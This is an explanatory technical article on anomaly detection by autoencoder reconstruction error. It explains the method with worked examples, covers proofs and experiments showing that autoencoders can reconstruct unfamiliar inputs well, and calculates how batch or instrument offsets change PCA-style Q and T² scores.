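# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error, and what happens when the data come from a new batch or subject

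## How reconstruction error becomes a score for unfamiliar inputs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. After training on a collection of examples, it rebuilds similar inputs with small errors. To detect unfamiliar inputs, engineers measure how far the rebuilt version of a new input is from the original and treat a large error as a sign that the input differs from the training examples. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, count autoencoders among the most widely adopted deep-learning methods for anomaly detection. Their uses include predictive maintenance, network security, medical imaging and video surveillance.

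The training collection, or reference data, defines what counts as familiar. An input drawn from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). In practice, new data differ from the reference data in several ways at once. A scan with a tumour may also come from a new hospital, and a recording of a worn bearing may also come from a new microphone. A detector can therefore detect a change and still be of little use, because it may be detecting the new hospital or microphone rather than the tumour or the wear.

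The idea of scoring inputs by reconstruction error is older than deep learning. Principal component analysis (PCA), introduced by Karl Pearson in 1901, replaces each data point with the nearest point on a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space, and the distance between the two points can serve as an outlier score. Neural autoencoders appeared in the 1980s. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) credit Sakurada and Yairi's 2014 work as a pioneering use of autoencoders to detect anomalies.

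### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

The first half of the network, the encoder E, takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers such as pixel intensities or sensor readings. It returns a code E(x), a list of m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The narrow layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder D, turns the code back into n numbers, the reconstruction D(E(x)). Subtracting the reconstruction from the input leaves the residual, and the score is the squared length of the residual:

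s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The score is the sum of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction over all n positions. Many authors divide this sum by n to get the mean squared error, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. A higher score means a less familiar input.

Training minimises this same score. The network's weights start at random values. The training algorithm then repeatedly takes a handful of reference examples, computes their average score, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. If the code were as long as the input, the network could pass every input through unchanged and give everything a score of zero. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) point out this danger in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. With a shorter code, called the bottleneck, the network can accurately reconstruct only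 inputs whose n numbers depend on one another in some regular way, and training fits it to the regularities of the reference data.

In a small example, each input has two numbers and the bottleneck is one number wide. The reference data are four points close to the diagonal: (1.1, 0.9), (1.9, 2.1), (2.9, 3.1) and (4.1, 3.9). In the best linear autoencoder for these points, the encoder averages the two coordinates and the decoder outputs that average twice. The point (1.1, 0.9) gets the code 1.0 and the reconstruction (1, 1), so the residual is (0.1, −0.1) and the score is 0.1² + (−0.1)² = 0.02. The other three reference points also score 0.02.

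The new input (3.5, 3.5) lies on the diagonal, so its code is 3.5, its reconstruction is (3.5, 3.5), and its score is 0. The new input (4, 1) lies off the diagonal. Its code is 2.5, its reconstruction is (2.5, 2.5), and its residual is (1.5, −1.5), so its score is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5, more than two hundred times the score of any reference point. Neither coordinate of (4, 1) is unusual on its own, since the reference data contain values near 4 and near 1 in both positions. The score is high because the two coordinates are far apart, while those of each reference point are nearly equal.

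This small network does the same thing as PCA. More generally, Ruff and colleagues note that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and a linear decoder recovers the subspace that PCA finds. With nonlinear layers, an autoencoder can fit a curve instead of a straight line.

### The learned manifold

In the example, the decoder's output lies on the diagonal whatever code it receives. The learned manifold is the set of all outputs that a trained decoder can produce. With a one-number bottleneck it is a line or a curve, with two numbers a surface, and so on, in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. *Geometric Autoencoders* (Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht, 2023) calls this set the reconstruction manifold and notes that the decoder determines the manifold, while the encoder determines each input's position on it.

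From this follows an inequality on which much of the later argument rests. The reconstruction of x is always some point on the learned manifold M. No point on M can be closer to x than the closest one. So

s(x) ≥ (distance from x to M)²

and the two sides are equal only when the encoder happens to choose the code of a nearest point.

A worse encoder for the same four points shows the gap. Suppose it copies the first coordinate and ignores the second, while the decoder still outputs the code as both coordinates. The learned manifold is the same diagonal as before.

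| Input | Squared distance to the diagonal | Score, averaging encoder | Score, first-coordinate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9), a reference point | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| (3.5, 3.5), new, on the line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1), new, off the line | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Training would reject the first-coordinate encoder because it doubles the error on the reference data. Otto, Macchio and Rowley (2023) point out in *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders* that, in general, the squared-error objective pushes the encoder to project at right angles to the manifold, towards the nearest point on it. But this push comes only from the reference data, so the code for an input far from them is whatever the fitted weights happen to give.

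Even where the push applies, the encoder may not learn the nearest-point rule. According to Nazari and colleagues, its architecture may be unable to express the rule, an input may have several nearest points (the centre of a sphere is equally far from all of its surface), or the manifold may not include its own edge, so that there is always a slightly closer point. Otto and colleagues add that ordinary autoencoders are generally not projections. A projection does not move a point that is already on the surface, but an autoencoder can. Adriaens, Bainier and colleagues measured this movement in *Neuromodulated Constrained Autoencoders for Context-Dependent Manifold Learning* (2026) by feeding networks their own outputs, using data from a simulated pendulum with sixteen degrees of freedom. The outputs of ordinary autoencoders moved by roughly 0.1 on the second pass, compared with about 0.00001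 for networks built to be true projections. An input exactly on the learned manifold can therefore have a score above zero.

Because of the inequality, a low score proves that the input is close to the learned manifold, but a high score doesn't prove that it is far away, since the encoder may have mapped it to a poor code. An input close to the manifold can still be far from the reference data, because the diagonal extends well past (4.1, 3.9).

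### From a score to an alarm

A score becomes a detector when someone decides how high is too high. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Train the autoencoder on most of the reference data.
2. Freeze it, so that its weights stay fixed when new data arrive.
3. Score the reference inputs kept out of training.
4. Choose a threshold from those scores, for example their 95th percentile, the value that 95% of them fall below.
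5. Score each new input and flag it if the score exceeds the threshold.

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) applies this recipe to medical images with two refinements. First, a large pretrained image network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the autoencoder compresses that list, instead of the pixels, to 128 numbers. Second, the score uses the residual's Mahalanobis distance instead of its squared length. This distance measures a deviation relative to the data's spread in each direction, so a small residual can add a lot to the score in directions where reference residuals hardly vary.

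Step 3 matters because a network usually rebuilds the examples it was trained on a little better than fresh ones, so a threshold taken from training errors tends to be too low. Some users take it from training errors anyway. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of engine sensor data, sets the threshold at the mean of the training errors plus a multiple (for instance 2.5) of their standard deviation. Raising the multiple gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

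A false positive is a normal input that the detector flags, and a false negative is an anomaly that it misses. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, about one normal input in twenty will be a false positive, provided that new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Even then, if one input in a thousand is anomalous and the detector catches every anomaly, it will raise about fifty false alarms for each true one. Ruff and colleagues advise accepting more false alarms where a missed anomaly could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, and fewer where a monitoring system produces large volumes of data.

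Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. For example, if three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 5 and two anomalies score 4 and 9, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

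If a noisier instrument tripled all five scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83 because their order would not change. But a threshold fixed beforehand at 4.5 would flag two of the three normal inputs instead of one. AUROC computed within the new data does not reveal this kind of increase in false positives.

A score can rank anomalies above normal inputs well and still miss most of them at a given threshold. *RankShift* (2026), a study of shifts in categorical records, reports an AUROC of 0.983 on a collection of computer logs, but its detector caught only 21.3% of the anomalies at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. The detector is not an autoencoder, but the same arithmetic applies to any score. If the threshold had been at the 95th percentile of the normal test scores, each missed anomaly would have outscored at most 95% of the normal inputs, and the AUROC could not have exceeded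 about 0.96. So if both figures describe the same test data, the threshold was higher than intended.

### One input or a whole batch

The procedure above evaluates each input separately. A different task is to evaluate a whole batch, which is a group of inputs collected together that share the effects of one instrument, site, day or protocol.

A bakery sells loaves of 800 grams, which vary by about 15 grams either way. A check on individual loaves will catch one that weighs 700 grams, but not one that weighs 790. But if two hundred loaves from one morning average 790 grams, something is wrong with the scale or the dough, even if no single loaf looks unusual. The average of two hundred loaves should vary by only about one gram.

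Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat the batch problem as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. They observe that with a single new example, the problem reduces to anomaly detection. They tried batches of 10 to 10,000 images. Some of their tests used an autoencoder, but they compared its bottleneck codes, 32 numbers per image, rather than its reconstruction error. Their method can establish that a batch has shifted, but not whether any given member is out-of-distribution. Conversely, a score for single inputs can miss a small shift common to all of them unless someone looks at the whole batch's scores together.

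### Anomalies and nuisance shifts

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". The user decides what counts as normal. A bank that monitors logins wants to detect anomalies such as a thief in a distant country trying to get into a customer's account. When the customer logs in from a hotel on a business trip abroad, the country and computer are just as unusual, but the warning is a nuisance.

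Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, make the same distinction in factory inspection. They define nuisance variation as changes in how the pictures are taken, such as lighting, background or viewpoint, that alter the image but not the state of the product. A detector that measures deviation from pictures taken under the old lighting will give flawless parts a high score under new lighting. In biology and medicine, the nuisance variation can come from the subjects themselves. Ruff and colleagues note that differences between healthy people are often at least as large as those between healthy and sick people.

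One user may want to detect a shift that another wants the score to ignore. Di Salvo and colleagues take chest X-rays of adults as reference data and X-rays of children as the unfamiliar set, so a high score on a healthy child counts as a success. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep a diagnostic program built for adults from being used on children. For a radiologist who uses the score to find disease, a healthy child with a high score is a false positive. The formula for s(x) is the same in both cases.

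### The assumption under test

Everything so far depends on the premise, stated by Mittag and colleagues, that a model trained only on normal data rebuilds normal patterns more accurately than abnormal ones.

For reconstruction error to identify unfamiliar inputs, it must be low on inputs like the reference data and high on everything else. Training lowers the error on the reference data, and held-out reference data show whether it stays low on new inputs of the same kind. But the training objective averages only over reference inputs, so it does not require a high error on others. The hope is that the bottleneck will keep that error high, because a code with room for the regularities of the reference data should have no room left for those of other inputs. Bouman and Heskes (2025) argue in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this cannot be relied on, since an autoencoder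 may reconstruct inputs far from all its training data almost perfectly.

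## Proofs that unfamiliar inputs can be reconstructed well

Bouman and Heskes first show, in a few lines of algebra, that PCA can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. They then extend the argument to linear autoencoders, where it holds exactly, and to nonlinear ones, where it holds in part.

### The subspace that PCA retains

PCA finds the mean μ of the reference data and the d directions in which the data vary most. These directions have unit length and stand at right angles to one another. Written side by side as columns, they form a matrix V. To reconstruct x, PCA subtracts the mean, keeps the part that lies along the d directions, and adds the mean back:

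R(x) = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ)

The retained subspace consists of all points μ + Vc, where c is any list of d numbers. Take one of them, a = μ + Vc. Because the columns of V have unit length and stand at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

R(a) = μ + V(VᵀV)c = μ + Vc = a

and the score of a is zero. Nothing in this calculation limits the size of c. The vector Vc is as long as c, so a lies at distance ‖c‖ from the mean, and its distance from any reference point x is at least ‖c‖ − ‖x − μ‖. With a long enough c, a is as far from every reference point as one likes, and its score is still zero.

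In the example of the four points near the diagonal, the mean is (2.5, 2.5) and the retained subspace is the diagonal. The input (100, 100) scores zero, although the nearest reference point is almost 136 units away and scores 0.02. If the two numbers were the temperature and pressure in a sealed boiler, which rise together, a boiler about to burst would score as more normal than any boiler in the reference data, provided both readings had risen in step. A constant offset from a new instrument would also go undetected if it pointed along the diagonal.

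This is the worst case as Bouman and Heskes define it, an input far from all the training data that scores no higher than the lowest-scoring training point. They trace the algebra to a 1988 paper by Bourlard and Kamp.

### Linear autoencoders learn the same subspace

A linear autoencoder multiplies the centred input by a matrix A to get the code, then multiplies the code by a matrix B to get the reconstruction. Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that the squared error of such a network has a unique minimum, at which BA equals VVᵀ. The network therefore finds the PCA subspace, and the proof for PCA applies to it line by line.

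The two matrices may look nothing like V. If G is any invertible matrix, replacing A by GA and B by BG⁻¹ changes every code but leaves the product the same. For example, an encoder for the diagonal could output ten times the average of the two coordinates, and the decoder could divide by ten. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains that this is why the network learns the principal subspace but not the individual directions. The score depends only on the product, so the choice of G does not affect detection. Adding constant terms to the two layers does not help either, since Bouman and Heskes show that their best values just reproduce the subtraction of the mean.

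The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum, which may not happen when the decoder has to reuse the encoder's weights. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) describes networks of this kind with narrow bottlenecks that start from large random weights and become trapped in directions along which the data do not vary. A trapped network reconstructs its own reference data badly, so the user would see the problem in the training error. Networks that pass this check are close to the PCA solution and, like PCA, can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

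### Far from the data, ReLU networks become linear

Most modern networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a convex region, which means the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. A straight path that leaves a region therefore never returns to it. Since the number of patterns is finite, a straight path that continues forever must eventually enter its last region, and from there on the network is linear plus a constant.

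This result appears as a lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) had already used it to show that classifiers built from ReLUs almost always assign a class with high confidence to inputs far from their training data.

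The lemma does not establish how far out the last region begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this distance hardly matters, because predictions become nearly linear just outside the training range. They trained ReLU networks of different depths and widths on nonlinear functions, and straight lines fitted to the predictions there explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. Their theorem on how quickly the predictions become linear covers only infinitely wide networks with two layers, so it does not apply to an autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck. Their networks also predicted a single number instead of reconstructing the input.

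An autoencoder must be linear at great distances to miss unfamiliar inputs there, but linearity alone is not enough. Suppose an input moves outwards by t units in the direction v, in a region where the network multiplies by the matrix M. The residual changes by t(v − Mv). If Mv equals v, the score stays the same however large t becomes. Otherwise, the score eventually grows with the square of t. Training pushes Mv towards v in directions along which the reference data vary, because the network must reconstruct that variation, and nothing undoes the match where the data end.

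Detection can fail even when the network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs imperfectly. Suppose the network reproduces 99% of any movement along the diagonal past the last reference point. The residual then grows by 0.01 per unit of distance, and the score reaches the reference points' own 0.02 only when the input is about 14 units past that point. This distance is more than three times the length of the stretch that the reference data cover.

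Bouman and Heskes give a small example in which some unfamiliar inputs are reconstructed perfectly. Their reference data lie on the diagonal, and a single ReLU unit computes the code, with a bias large enough to keep the unit on for all the data. The network perfectly reconstructs every reference point and every point further out along the diagonal in one direction. Far enough in the other direction, the unit switches off and the reconstruction is no longer perfect. For example, if the code is the average of the two coordinates when that is positive and zero otherwise, the input (−5, −5) is reconstructed as (0, 0) and gets a score of 50, while (100, 100) gets a score of zero.

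They then trained small networks on two-dimensional data and mapped the error over the surrounding plane, marking every place where the mean squared error fell below 0.1. Each cloud of data had 100 points, and most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. With a single round cloud and ReLUs, reconstruction was near-perfect in an area well outside the data, with lower errors than in much of the area the data occupied. In the opposite direction the encoder and decoder no longer matched so well, but low errors occurred there too. With data along a parabola, the low-error areas outside the data were larger still, and they also appeared in a deeper network with up to 100 units in a layer.

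### Bounded units and the gap between clusters

A sigmoid unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the last layer before the output consists of sigmoids, every output coordinate is a weighted sum of such numbers plus a constant, so the learned manifold fits inside a finite box. The score is at least the squared distance to that manifold, so an input far enough outside the box must have a large score, whatever the encoder does. Consistent with this, Bouman and Heskes found that a sigmoid network trained on one round cloud learned a manifold that ran from one end of the data to the other and no further.

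They attribute the difference between the two kinds of unit to smoothness, since the ReLU has a kink and the sigmoid does not. The argument about the box suggests that boundedness matters more. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network of GELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU that rise without limit on only one side, diverged on both sides. Deep networks of sigmoids are hard to train, so image models usually have ReLUs inside the network and a sigmoid at the output, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

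A bounded manifold can still pass through places where there are no data. When Bouman and Heskes trained the sigmoid network on two separate clouds of data, a strip of low error appeared between them, at right angles to the line joining the clouds. No point in the strip had lower error than all of the normal data, but a substantial part of the strip had lower error than many normal points. The ReLU network also reconstructed an area between the clouds well. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible had barely moved from their random starting values.

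### Constructed digits

Bouman and Heskes tested images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Their autoencoder had two convolutional layers on each side of a bottleneck of only two numbers. They made the bottleneck this narrow to rule out plain copying as the explanation.

With two numbers in the code, one can search every code on a grid. For each one they decoded an image, fed that image back into the network, and measured the error of the second pass. The first network had seen only the digits 4, 5 and 7. Near the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the training data, they found an image that shares features with those digits but looks like none of them. Its error was 0.014. The lowest error of any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, had a small blind spot where the two classes meet. The image there mixes a 0 with a 1,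 and its error was 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for the training images. (They describe the error as a mean over pixels, but a mean of squared differences between values from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so these are probably sums.)

The gap somewhat overstates the result, because a real handwritten digit has details that two numbers cannot encode, and these add to its error. An image from the decoder lies on the learned manifold by construction, so it has no such details, and its error measures only how far the second pass moves it. Still, any threshold taken from the training errors would accept both images.

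Good reconstruction is sometimes desirable even where there are few training images. At the edge of the region for the digit 1, the second network had another area of low error with few training images in it. The images there were 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would want accepted as familiar.

How easily Bouman and Heskes could find a blind area also depended on which digits they used and on the random seed that set the starting weights. In some runs, a blind area disappeared after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and returned after the next. A user with known anomalies could train several networks and keep one that detects them. But people usually choose an autoencoder because they have no known anomalies. They can then test only on reference data, and two networks can do equally well on those data even when one has a blind area that the other lacks.

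Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a detector for blind spots before using it. If the code has two numbers, a grid search with 100 values for each covers 10,000 points. With 32 numbers and only ten values for each, the grid has 10³² points, so for larger networks they propose an optimiser that adjusts a code step by step to find an unfamiliar image with a low reconstruction error. Finding such an image proves that the detector has a blind spot, but a failed search proves little because the optimiser may have started in the wrong places.

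### Two lines and the plane they span

Both failures, on the strip between the clouds and on the mixture of 0 and 1, occur between groups of normal data. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) explains these failures geometrically. It treats each normal group as a flat subspace or, if the group is curved, as the flat space tangent to it at a given point. It distinguishes three sets. The union contains every point that belongs to at least one group. The join is the smallest flat space that contains all the groups, so it also contains sums of points from different groups. The meet contains only the points that all the groups share.

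Suppose a machine has three sensors, and each reading is measured from its resting value. Only the first reading varies in mode A, only the second varies in mode B, and the third never changes. The normal data then lie on the first and second axes of three-dimensional space. The union of these two lines is a cross, their join is the plane containing both, and their meet is the point (0, 0, 0).

A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both lines must rebuild the entire plane. Let P be the matrix that takes an input to its reconstruction. If P leaves (2, 0, 0) unchanged and also leaves (0, 2, 0) unchanged, then

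P(2, 2, 0) = P(2, 0, 0) + P(0, 2, 0) = (2, 2, 0)

because a linear map of a sum is the sum of the maps. Every point of the plane is such a sum. The reading (2, 2, 0), in which the machine appears to be in both modes at once, gets a score of zero though nothing like it occurs in the reference data. Small errors on the lines do not rescue the detector. If the residuals of the two parts have length at most 0.1, the residual of the sum has length at most 0.2.

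A nonlinear network with the same two-number bottleneck can do better. Let its first code number be

max(0, x − |y|) − max(0, −x − |y|)

where x and y are the first two readings, and let the second be the same with x and y exchanged. ReLUs can compute this exactly. The decoder outputs the two code numbers followed by a zero. On either line the formula returns the input, and where |x| equals |y| it returns zero. The table compares this network with two linear ones. The first has a two-number bottleneck and so keeps the plane. The second has a one-number bottleneck and keeps only the first axis, as it will if the readings in mode A vary more than those in mode B.

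| Input | Linear, two numbers | ReLU, two numbers | Linear, one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), normal, mode A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0), normal, mode B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 0), both modes at once | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 2), third sensor moves | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Yamaç and colleagues call the failure in the second column join blindness. Both two-number networks reconstruct all normal data with exactly zero error, so the training objective doesn't favour the one that keeps only the cross. To favour it, they propose an extra training term that penalises good reconstruction of perturbed inputs.

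They also ran the comparison on simulated data with two normal groups and anomalies between them. If a network keeps exactly the join, all normal inputs and all such anomalies score zero, so the AUROC must be 0.5. Their linear network had an AUROC of 0.422 with a one-number code and 0.456 with a two-number code. A ReLU network with a two-number code had an AUROC of 1.000. Its average error on normal test inputs was somewhat larger than that of the linear network with the same width, 0.244 against 0.143, but its average error on the anomalies was 1.624.

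### Too little capacity

The last column of the table shows the opposite kind of error. The normal reading in mode B scores 4, the same as both anomalies, because the bottleneck is too narrow to represent the second line. Yamaç and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a narrow bottleneck keeps what the groups have in common. They call this meet preference.

Suppose the third sensor is a thermometer that varies in both modes, with variance 1. The first reading has variance 1.5 in mode A, and the second has variance 1.5 in mode B. Each mode supplies half of the data. Over the whole collection, the thermometer still has variance 1, but the first and second readings each have variance 0.75, because each is zero half of the time. A linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck therefore keeps the thermometer and discards the two readings that distinguish the modes, although each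 varies more than the thermometer within its own mode. The normal reading (2, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1) and scores 4. With ten modes, the autoencoder would keep the thermometer unless the mode-specific readings had more than ten times its variance. The proof assumes that the groups have equal sizes, the same mean and the same variances, and that the mode-specific directions are at right angles to one another.

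Widening the bottleneck fixes the poor reconstruction of normal points, but it can also let the network reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021), a study of anomaly detection in particle physics, uses the circle as one of its examples of data whose shape makes some normal points look anomalous. If normal data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder's code is a single number, some normal point must have a score of at least 1. As a point moves halfway round the circle, it and the point opposite swap places, so the difference between their codes changes sign and must be zero somewhere along the way. There, the two points have the same code and hence the same reconstruction. They are 2 units apart, so the reconstruction is at least 1 unit from one of them. This holds for any continuous network, however many units it has outside the bottleneck.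 A two-number code removes the problem, but a linear network will then reconstruct every point in the circle's plane, including the empty centre.

### How often real inputs are affected

The proofs show that blind regions exist, but how many anomalies fall into them depends on where the anomalies are, which no proof about the network can determine. In the machine example, suppose the linear network keeps the plane and the threshold is 0.01, so any reading within 0.1 of the plane passes. If faults scattered readings evenly over a cube from −1 to 1 on every axis, the detector would miss 10% of them. If the only fault ran both modes at once and left the third sensor unaffected, the detector would miss every anomaly.

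Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt Bouman and Heskes's network with a two-number code for the digits 4, 5 and 7, and tested it on real images of the other seven digits instead of constructed ones. The AUROC was 0.866, and it rose to 0.893 with a nine-number code. So most real anomalies scored above most normal images, although Bouman and Heskes had found an image that scored below all the normal images in this type of network.

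The average combines very different results for different digits. Yamaç and colleagues trained a two-stage network on the same three digits. At a threshold that about 3% of normal images exceeded, the image error flagged about 97% of the 2s and 95% of the 0s, but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. They attribute the missed 1s to join blindness, since a 1 lies close to the space that the 4s, 5s and 7s span. They attribute the missed 9s to the squared pixel difference, which is small between many 9s and normal digits.

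Yoon, Noh and Park had earlier found, in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021), that an autoencoder trained on all the MNIST digits also accurately rebuilt other kinds of unfamiliar input: fragments of digits, characters from Omniglot (a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets) and all-black images. It could not rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not just learned to copy. They attribute the problem to the lack of a constraint that probability distributions have. A distribution must add up to one, so a model that assigns more probability to the training data has to assign less elsewhere, whereas an autoencoder can lower its error on the training data and on a black image at the same time. A detector based on reconstruction error could therefore miss a broken digit scanner that sends only black frames.

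## What a change of source does to the score, calculated on a linear model

A new scanner or microphone can raise the scores of normal inputs. The increase depends on which direction the new device shifts the data, and for a linear autoencoder one can calculate it exactly.

Process engineers have relied on this kind of calculation for decades. They record the temperatures, pressures and flow rates in a plant, fit PCA to a period when it ran well, and compute the squared distance of each new reading from the retained subspace. They call this the Q statistic or the squared prediction error, and it equals the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder. *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (Jackson and Mudholkar, 1979) proposed one test for the residual of a single observation and another for a group of observations. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework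 for keeping chemical processes running through faults, still uses the statistic, and *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies the same distance to feature vectors.

### Offsets along the plane and off it

Suppose that every normal input in the reference data has the form

x = μ + Vc + ε

where μ is the mean, the d columns of V are the directions of a flat plane, c is the input's position on that plane, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance v, independent in each of the n features. Suppose also that the autoencoder has learned this plane exactly. A new batch then adds the same vector b, its offset, to every input.

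Let P = I − VVᵀ, the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to the plane. Since PV = 0, the residual is

P(Vc + ε + b) = Pε + Pb

and the score is its squared length:

s = ‖Pε‖² + 2(Pε)·(Pb) + ‖Pb‖²

The noise has variance v in each of the n − d directions perpendicular to the plane, so the first term averages (n − d)v. The middle term averages zero because the noise is as likely to point with the offset as against it. Hence

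mean score = (n − d)v + ‖Pb‖²

Only the part of the offset b perpendicular to the plane adds to the score. The part along the plane changes the code by Vᵀb but not the residual, because PCA perfectly reconstructs any point on its subspace, however distant.

If θ is the angle between the offset and the plane, ‖Pb‖² equals ‖b‖² sin²θ. Li and Zhao (2026) derive this formula for data without noise in *S2S-FDD*. For any offset that lies in the plane, sin θ is zero, so their further claim that sin θ cannot fall below a certain positive number does not hold for every offset. Sun and Qin (2018) state in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control* that if a fault's projection off the plane is zero, no increase in its size will make Q detect it.

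With n features and a d-dimensional plane, an offset in a random direction has on average (n − d)/n of its squared length off the plane. For 50 features and a two-dimensional plane, that is 96%. An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck is therefore sensitive to most arbitrary disturbances, including harmless ones. But real offsets need not point in random directions. According to *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, MNN Correct, a method for removing batch effects, assumes that they are smaller than the biological variation and at right angles to it, which may not always be true. If they are at right angles to it and the plane contains the biological variation, the whole batch effect goes into the score.

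### Fifty features and a two-dimensional plane

With n = 50, d = 2 and v = 0.01, the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean score of a normal input is 48 × 0.01 = 0.48. The score divided by v is a sum of 48 squared standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with 48 degrees of freedom. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 65.17, so the threshold is 0.652.

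With an offset, the score divided by v follows the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which has one extra parameter, ‖Pb‖²/v. For an offset of length 0.6 at right angles to the plane, this parameter is 36. The table gives the share of inputs above the threshold for this offset and several other cases.

| Inputs | Mean score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, reference batch | 0.48 | 5% |
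| Normal, offset 0.6 along the plane | 0.48 | 5% |
| Normal, offset 0.6 at 45° to the plane | 0.66 | 50% |
| Normal, offset 0.6 off the plane | 0.84 | 89% |
| Normal, offset 0.1 off the plane | 0.49 | 6% |
| Normal, no offset, noise variance 0.012 | 0.576 | 25% |
| Anomaly in the reference batch, 0.5 off the plane | 0.73 | 70% |

An offset of length 0.6 spread evenly over 50 features shifts each one by 0.085, less than the standard deviation of its noise. Checking each feature separately would not show anything unusual about these inputs, but the detector flags almost nine in ten of them.

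The last row is for inputs from the reference batch that a fault or lesion has moved 0.5 off the plane. The detector flags 70% of these anomalies and separates them well from normal inputs in the same batch, with an AUROC of about 0.93. But the anomalies score higher than normal inputs from the new batch only about 30% of the time.

Anomalies in the new batch carry the offset too, so their scores depend on the anomaly's direction relative to the offset. If the anomaly is at right angles to the offset, the squared lengths sum to 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, and the AUROC within the new batch is still about 0.85. If it points directly against the offset, the two partly cancel, leaving a displacement of 0.1, and the detector flags about 6% of the anomalies and 89% of the normal inputs. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the anomalies rank below the normal inputs.

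The sixth row has no offset, only a noise variance one fifth higher, which makes the noise about 10% larger in each feature. This raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 25%, because the score adds up 48 small increases and the threshold is less than two standard deviations above the original mean score.

Sun and Qin also give a condition that guarantees detection. The perpendicular part of the offset must exceed the threshold distance, here √0.652 or about 0.81, by at least the length of the noise. If the noise can be as long as the threshold distance, the guarantee requires an offset of about 1.6. An offset of 0.6 is still enough to flag most inputs, because the noise is spread over 48 directions and is nearly perpendicular to the offset, so it rarely cancels much of the offset.

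### Looking along the plane as well

Because Q cannot detect movement along the plane, engineers pair it with a second statistic. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, recommend Hotelling's T², the squared Mahalanobis distance of the code from its mean. They used both statistics to monitor a simulated polyethylene reactor. When deposits began to build up in the reactor's second section, both quickly passed their limits, before laboratory results on the product would have been available.

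T² is poor at detecting an offset that is small compared with the normal variation along the plane. If the codes in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a T² threshold set to flag 5% of normal inputs flags about 8% of them after an offset of 0.6 along the plane. Q would flag 89% after an offset of the same size off the plane.

Whether an offset appears in Q or in T² also depends on the width of the bottleneck. Tamura and Tsujita (2004), in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions and Sensitivity*, varied the number of retained components in a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors. Q with 11 components was insensitive to a constant error in one flow sensor, but T² with 12 components was sensitive to it. They attribute this difference to a component that points close to the fault's direction. A model that retains this component reconstructs movement in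 that direction as normal variation.

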